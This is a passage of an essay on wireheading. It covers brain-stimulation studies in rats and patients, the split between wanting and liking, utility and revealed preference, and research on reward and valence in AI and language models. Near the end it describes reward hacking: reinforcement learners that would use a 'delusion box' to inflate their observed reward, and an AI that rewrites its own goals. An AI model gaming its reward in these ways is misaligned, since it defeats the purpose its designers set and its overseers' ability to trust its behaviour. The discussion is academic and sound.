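Delgado also gives results for 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, who had 643 electrode contacts between them, mostly in the front part of the brain. At 360 contacts, stimulation left them relaxed, with a feeling of well-being or slight sleepiness. At 31, they smiled, felt good and sometimes wanted more. They clearly enjoyed the stimulation at only eight, where they laughed out loud and asked for more. About 200 contacts produced anxiety, sadness, fear or other unpleasant reactions, and another 38 produced mixed results.

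At the remaining three contacts, the patients enjoyed the stimulation at first, then were completely satisfied and wanted no more for a while. The researchers labelled these responses "orgasm". Ranking sites by the number of presses would have put these three near the bottom. Like a high pressing rate, a low one may therefore be a poor guide to pleasure, because people stop when a pleasure satisfies them.

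Two of Delgado's patients, both women with epilepsy, came close to the exclamations of pleasure that Berridge and Kringelbach found lacking in B-19's case. When he stimulated one woman's right temporal lobe, she felt a pleasant tingling down her left side, giggled and said she enjoyed it "very much". The other felt pleasantly relaxed when he stimulated her amygdala, which lies deep in the same lobe. Both became openly affectionate towards the therapist. They behaved with normal reserve in control interviews, and stimulating other points did not have the same effect, which makes it less likely that they were just being polite. But Delgado controlled the current, so his experiments did not measure how hard the women would have worked for it.

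When researchers injected acetylcholine, a signalling chemical, into the septal area of two epileptic patients, the patients' mood changed from unhappiness to contentment and euphoria, usually with sexual feelings. This was chemical rather than electrical stimulation, but it makes it more believable that septal stimulation gave B-19 real pleasure.

Valenstein criticized both Delgado and Heath for poor controls and exaggerated results, so modern reports would be welcome. Mind Hacks mentions one from 2005, about a man with Parkinson's disease who had an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target for treating the disease. He found that switching the device on and off gave him a "morphine like" sensation, and he grew quite fond of it.

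Surgeons have also placed electrodes in the human medial forebrain bundle to treat severe depression. Several teams report quick and lasting improvement, and some patients relapsed when the stimulation stopped and recovered when it resumed. But according to Pallikaras and Shizgal, longer randomised trials have not shown a clear difference between real and sham stimulation. The current normally runs all the time, with no button to press, and relief from depression is not the same as enjoying the current. Panksepp, who helped to write several of the early reports, thought that this tract drives eager anticipation and that enjoying the thing anticipated depends on other circuits. If he was right, a wirehead might feel permanently on the verge of something good, which is very like what the man with narcolepsy described.

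### The answer site by site

Whether a wirehead enjoys the current seems to vary with the electrode's location in the brain, and how sure anyone can be depends on what the researchers measured.

| Site | Evidence of pursuit | Evidence about pleasure | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral hypothalamus, rats | Thousands of presses an hour | Filmed reactions: tastes became no more "liked" | Strong "wanting"; pleasure in the current itself unknown |
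| Midbrain dopamine neurons, rats (light) | Long lever holding | None in this experiment | "Wanting", judging by other dopamine research |
| Septal area, people | Up to 1,500 presses in a session | Reports of pleasure, nearly all through the experimenters | Some pleasure, with an unsatisfied urge |
| Sensory thalamus, one woman | Use all day, despite harm | Doctors' report of pleasurable erotic feelings, with anxiety | Some pleasure, but no happiness |
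| Subthalamic nucleus, one man | Repeated switching on and off | His description of a "morphine like" feeling | Pleasure |
| Temporal lobe, two women | Not measured | Their own words, giggling, comparison with other sites | Pleasure; strength of "wanting" unknown |
| Medial forebrain bundle, depressed patients | Not measured | Relief of depression, not clearly better than sham | Unknown |

The rat evidence and the human evidence rarely come from the same site. Berridge and Valenstein filmed rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, while the people who described pleasure mostly had theirs elsewhere. The patients treated for depression could allow a direct comparison, because their electrodes are in the tract that rats press hardest to stimulate. A researcher would have to give them a button and ask, after each press, how much they enjoyed it and how much they wanted to press again.

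## What follows for utility, preference and wireheading

Alexander thought the gap between wanting and liking mattered well beyond wireheads, because "large chunks of philosophy and economics" assume that the two are the same. His main example in *Are wireheads happy?* is utility. If you choose X over Y, he writes, then by definition X has the higher utility. He concludes that utility represents wanting, so maximizing it does not necessarily maximize happiness. Utility and happiness usually go together, but he suggests that they might not correlate at all in the worst cases, such as wireheading or an artificial intelligence without common sense.

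Suppose a woman has a free evening and can scroll through her phone or go for a walk. The scores below, out of ten, are invented.

| Activity | Pull at the moment of choice | Enjoyment while doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 8 | 2 |
| Walk | 3 | 7 |

She follows the stronger pull and picks up the phone. Ranked by choice, the phone wins; ranked by pleasure, the walk does. A utility function records only the choice. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a paper on the preferences of language models, gives the textbook definition. If she can compare any two options, and prefers A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, then we can give the options numbers such that

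$$U(x) > U(y) \iff x \succ y$$

where $x \succ y$ means that she prefers $x$ to $y$. Giving the phone 1 and the walk 0 satisfies this, and so does giving them 100 and 99. Her enjoyment doesn't enter into it. After ten such evenings she has had 20 points of enjoyment instead of 70, and has maximized utility every time.

### Family, iPhones and New Yorkers

Alexander uses the distinction between wanting and liking to challenge revealed preference, the view in economics that what people choose shows what they prefer, whatever they say. People say they value their families, then work overtime and buy iPhones. On the revealed preference view, they value the iPhone more and talk about family to look good. Alexander suggests instead that they enjoy their families more but feel more motivated to work and buy things. If so, they are telling the truth about what they enjoy, and the overtime is as much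 a "hijacking" of their preferences as a revelation of them. He allows that both accounts could be partly true. If people enjoy acting morally but feel driven to act selfishly, they may describe themselves as moral partly to look good and partly because that is what they enjoy.

The example depends on people enjoying time with their families more, which he doesn't establish. He appeals to happiness research, but a commenter who had read a fair amount of it listed child-rearing, commuting and stressful work among the things that make people unhappy. If that is right, devoted parents may be the ones who want something without much liking it.

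He also criticizes a remark by the economist Steven Landsburg, which he quotes from memory. Landsburg argues that two out of three New Yorkers tell pollsters they would live somewhere else given the choice, and since they all have the choice, they must be lying. (A commenter found a version in one of Landsburg's books where the figure is 39% and the New Yorkers say they would leave "if they could".) The inference is bad, but for reasons that have little to do with wanting and liking. As another commenter pointed out, ordinary people don't take "given the choice" to mean "if it is physically possible". Someone with a job and a lease in Brooklyn can want to leave, expect to be happier elsewhere, and stay because moving costs too much.

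An experiment published around the same time would have been a better example for Alexander. In *Lusting while loathing* (2010), people who had failed to win a prize were willing to pay more for it than the winners were, but were also more likely to trade it away once they got it. Paying and trading are both choices, but what the losers would pay implies that they valued the prize more than the winners did, while their trades imply that they valued it less.

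### Two meanings of "utility"

A commenter called Benthamite objected that Alexander was using "utility" in two senses. In decision theory it means a number that represents someone's preferences, as in the formula above, while ethicists discussing utilitarianism use it to mean pleasure or whatever else they think is good. The rat experiments therefore threaten only the "muddled view" that utilitarians ought to maximize the numbers that describe people's choices, not decision theory or utilitarianism itself.

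Another reader defended the post, arguing that Alexander never said he was using the decision theorists' definition and that some utilitarians might define the good by what people choose. Alexander accepted the criticism anyway, admitting that "in my mind I was definitely equivocating". A third commenter doubted the definition itself, since people make mistakes and their actions are only a rough guide even to what they prefer.

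If "wanting" can drive a choice without any matching pleasure, choices are poorer evidence of enjoyment than they look. This is a problem for anyone who wants to make people happier and relies on their choices, which are easy to observe, to learn what they enjoy. Someone who thinks that satisfying preferences is good in itself avoids this problem, but still has to decide whether a craving counts as a preference.

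### Decision utility and experienced utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had separated the two meanings of utility in the 1990s and added two more. Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, apply his scheme to the brain. Decision utility is the value a person places on something, as revealed by their choosing and pursuing it. Experienced utility is the pleasure of having it. Predicted utility is how much the person expects to like it, and remembered utility is how good they remember it being. Berridge and Aldridge treat "wanting" as one component of decision utility, and "liking" as close to experienced utility.

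Predicted utility lets Berridge and Aldridge distinguish a mistaken choice from an irrational one. If the woman expects to enjoy her phone at 8 and gets only 2, she has chosen badly but not irrationally, since she pursued what she thought she would like. If she correctly expects a 2 from the phone and a 7 from the walk, and reaches for the phone anyway, the phone's decision utility exceeds its predicted utility. They reserve the word "irrational" for this case. It also fits the desires Alexander was looking for, which experience fails to correct.

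Berridge and Aldridge think dopamine can produce this kind of choice. In Wyvell's experiment, the amphetamine was in the rats' brains for the whole half hour, but the frantic pressing came and went with the cue for sugar. If the drug had simply made the rats expect better sugar, they should have pressed harder between cues too. The cue might still have briefly raised the rats' expectations, so Berridge and Aldridge add recordings of neurons in the ventral pallidum. In that experiment, rats heard a tone, then a click ten seconds later, and then got sugar. The rats could predict everything that was coming from the tone. The click added almost no information but came when they were most eager. The neurons normally responded most to the tone. After amphetamine, or earlier repeated doses of it, they responded relatively more to the click. Berridge and Aldridge call this "not quite a final proof",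 which is fair, because it depends on their view of what each sound meant to the rat.

Some philosophers would resist separating desire from pleasure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes theories on which an experience is pleasant because the person desires it. On Richard Brandt's version, the person must want the experience to continue. A wirehead who wants that would by definition be having a pleasant experience, whatever their face showed. But Berridge and Aldridge suggest that the electrode makes the button and the act of pressing it irresistible, and someone can crave pressing a button without wanting the resulting feeling for its own sake. William Alston's version requires a desire for the experience's "felt quality", so it would not count such a craving as pleasure.

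### Impulse, habit and discounting

Several commenters thought that Alexander's everyday cases had simpler explanations. One pointed to effort. The second Pringle is already open in front of him, whereas a walk means getting up, and after years of overtime work is a habit while family time takes a decision. Others pointed to discounting, the tendency to give rewards less weight the later they come. A common formula is

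$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $A$ is the size of the reward, $D$ the delay and $k$ a measure of impatience. Say the woman needs ten minutes to get ready for her walk, and her $k$ is 0.5 per minute. At the moment of choice the phone is worth 2 to her and the walk 7/6, or about 1.2, so she picks up the phone. An hour earlier the phone was worth about 0.06 and the walk about 0.19, so she was planning to go out. She changes her mind without any separate "wanting" system, purely because the phone is immediate.

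This could easily explain the unwritten novel and the postponed yoga. It explains the Pringles less well, because the first one was just as immediate as the second, and it doesn't explain why a cue quadruples the extra pressing of a rat on amphetamine. It also doesn't much help someone who infers happiness from choices, because the impatient woman still spends ten evenings on her phone and enjoys them less.

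Alexander took up some of these explanations in *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* (2011). A reader had asked why a mind should have two forms of motivation. He answered that liking is how positive reinforcement feels from the inside and wanting is how being motivated feels, but warned that researchers in the field don't see it this way. Reinforcement depends on context, so people crave popcorn in a cinema but never at a used-car dealership. Occasional rewards can keep a golfer or a gambler going through hours they don't enjoy. The few seconds' effort of fetching a book they are loving from the next room can keep someone on Reddit. He concluded that in such cases talk of preference and utility is "not very useful". This goes too far, and further than the first post, where utility at least tracked wanting. One commenter saw nothing odd in a preference for popcorn that depends on where you are.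 Another replied that even if people don't have tidy preferences, they still have to decide what to aim for.

Alexander also lists people who say they care about the environment and then pollute, but a gap between wanting and liking isn't needed to explain this. A commenter answered that one person's pollution never ruins that person's environment, which depends on what everyone does. A driver who wants clean air can't get it by staying at home, and using less oil even lowers the price a little, which encourages others to burn more. So driving is almost no evidence of how much the driver values clean air.

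### A device that produces "liking"

Alexander's warning about wireheading applies to a wire that produces only "wanting". He knew this, and wrote that going too far towards liking risked a similar result, with the probe merely "stuck in a different part of the brain". Several readers thought a wire that produces liking was the interesting case. One expected future technology to produce love, insight and tranquillity as easily as a craving.

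A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, should welcome such a device, whether the pleasure comes from a friend or a wire. One commenter, a self-described hedonistic utilitarian, couldn't see why anyone would favour anything but "liking", and hoped to convert the universe into matter that feels pleasure. *Wireheading Done Right* argues that people use wireheading to end the conversation about hedonism, and that few try to make the best case for it. The device also need not make its owner stimulate themselves compulsively, like a rat pressing a lever. Taylor (2012), in *Wireheading*, quotes the Dalai Lama as saying in 2005 that he would be "the first patient" for a riskless electrode that removed negative emotions without harming intelligence or the critical mind. Those conditions are demanding, and relief from bad feelings is less than permanent bliss, but many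 people who recoil from wireheading might accept it on his terms.

Luke Muehlhauser argued the other side in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), saying that we desire more than pleasure and that programming an AI to maximize pleasure would be a mistake. He imagines a machine that would give you more than orgasmic pleasure for an abnormally long life, with engineers launching you into deep space so that nobody could ever interfere. Most people decline, he says, because they also want to visit Costa Rica and help the people they love. Since people can misjudge their own desires, he also cites Berridge's evidence that "wanting" and "liking" can occur separately. For example, rats that had never enjoyed intense salt "wanted" it the first time their bodies lacked salt.

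His thought experiment is a stronger argument than his neuroscience. An animal can pursue sugar more than it enjoys it, but this doesn't show that sugar has any value beyond the enjoyment, and a craving for cigarettes is a poor model for love of one's family. Commenters added that the argument refutes a claim about what people desire, whereas ethical hedonism is a claim about what is good. Some said they would use the machine, and one doubted that the refusals meant much, because so many people can't stop playing World of Warcraft. Still, many people refuse even when they fully believe in the promised pleasure, and a hedonist has to tell them that they are wrong about what matters to them.

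A third possibility is to follow what a person would choose after thinking it over, rather than pleasure or the strongest urge. One commenter wrote, "True preference is neither revealed nor felt". This view fits cases that are difficult for the other two. Portenoy's patient begged others to restrict her use of the stimulator, and her considered wish seems a better guide than her continued use of it. People also choose hard work, such as trying to cure a disease, knowing that they won't enjoy it. After careful thought, someone might accept an hour a day on a "liking" device but refuse a lifetime on it. It is difficult to find out what people would choose on reflection, and Alexander conceded that his argument made this harder. He ended the post by asking, without answering, which kind of good altruists and governments should respect.

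### Reward in machines

That closing question also covered friendly AIs, though Alexander said little else about them. One commenter replied that the distinction was "pretty standard economics", with wanting as expected utility and liking as the reward signal, or actual utility. Neither comparison holds, first because expected utility is a forecast, and "wanting" is irrational when its pull exceeds that forecast. "Liking" also differs from a reward signal, because it is the animal's own reaction and grows when the animal is hungry. In a standard reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward is an input that the designer defines.

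Later writers have matched "liking" to different parts of reinforcement learning. Brian Tomasik, in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), ties pleasure to the reward itself and not to the prediction error that dopamine seems to signal. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) instead matches "liking" to a learner's critic, which estimates how good things are, and "wanting" to its actor, which decides what to do. It also mentions Peter Dayan's proposal that "liking" is a quick first estimate of something's long-run worth. A reward and an estimate of future reward are different quantities, so the analogy is far from settled.

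None of these proposals shows that a machine feels anything, and a positive reward need not mean pleasure. In a task that never ends, a programmer can add the same amount to every reward, enough to make every penalty positive, without changing the best course of action. It would be odd if that turned a life of pain into a life of pleasure. In language models, the reward may not even reach the model. Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that the reward comes from outside during training and changes the model's weights directly, so the model need not represent it.

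The word "wireheading" has also acquired a meaning that doesn't involve pleasure. In a LessWrong post of November 2012 that links to Alexander's essay, an agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between its true utility and some substitute for it. This definition covers drug users and rats as well as an AI that rewrites its own goals. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares Olds and Milner's rat to a program that can put a box between itself and the world to raise the reward it observes. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had shown that reinforcement learners would choose to use such a box. Hibbard calls the analogy precise, and it is as a description of behaviour, but a program has no facial expressions that could show whether it likes the reward.

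Researchers looking for something like pleasure in language models have recently met the same problem of telling it apart from preference. Ren and colleagues (2026) borrowed Kahneman's term "experienced utility" for scores they built by asking models which of two conversations made them "more happy / less sad". Williams objects that such answers may reflect preferences or judgements instead of anything that works like pleasure. When models had a tool for ending conversations, they were more likely to end those with low scores, but they may have learned only that certain topics are inappropriate. Models can also prefer an outcome without working harder for it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produce better work when the outcome is one they rank highly. Blind judges preferred the work from the high-ranked condition 51.2% of the time, which is no better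 than chance.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) is the nearest thing to a lever experiment. Berg and Kaiser compared a model's internal activity while it read passages about good and bad states, and used the difference as a pattern they could add to its processing. They then gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, tools to apply or remove the pattern, without telling it what the pattern did. The model behaved more like an animal escaping a shock than like Olds's rat. It removed the strongest negative version on about 35% of turns, against about 7% for random patterns. But it applied the positive version in only 13.5% of conversations, not clearly more than the 10% when they had imposed no pattern beforehand.

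Berg and Kaiser call their method revealed preference and say it can't establish experience. It has the weakness Alexander complained of, since it measures what the model pursues or avoids. Another of their experiments makes felt pleasure look even less likely. When they added the pattern during a model's visits to one of two imaginary zones, the model later favoured or avoided that zone accordingly. The effect was about as large when the text said a woman named Maya made the visits, so the model seems to have stored a fact about the zone rather than a memory of how it had felt there.
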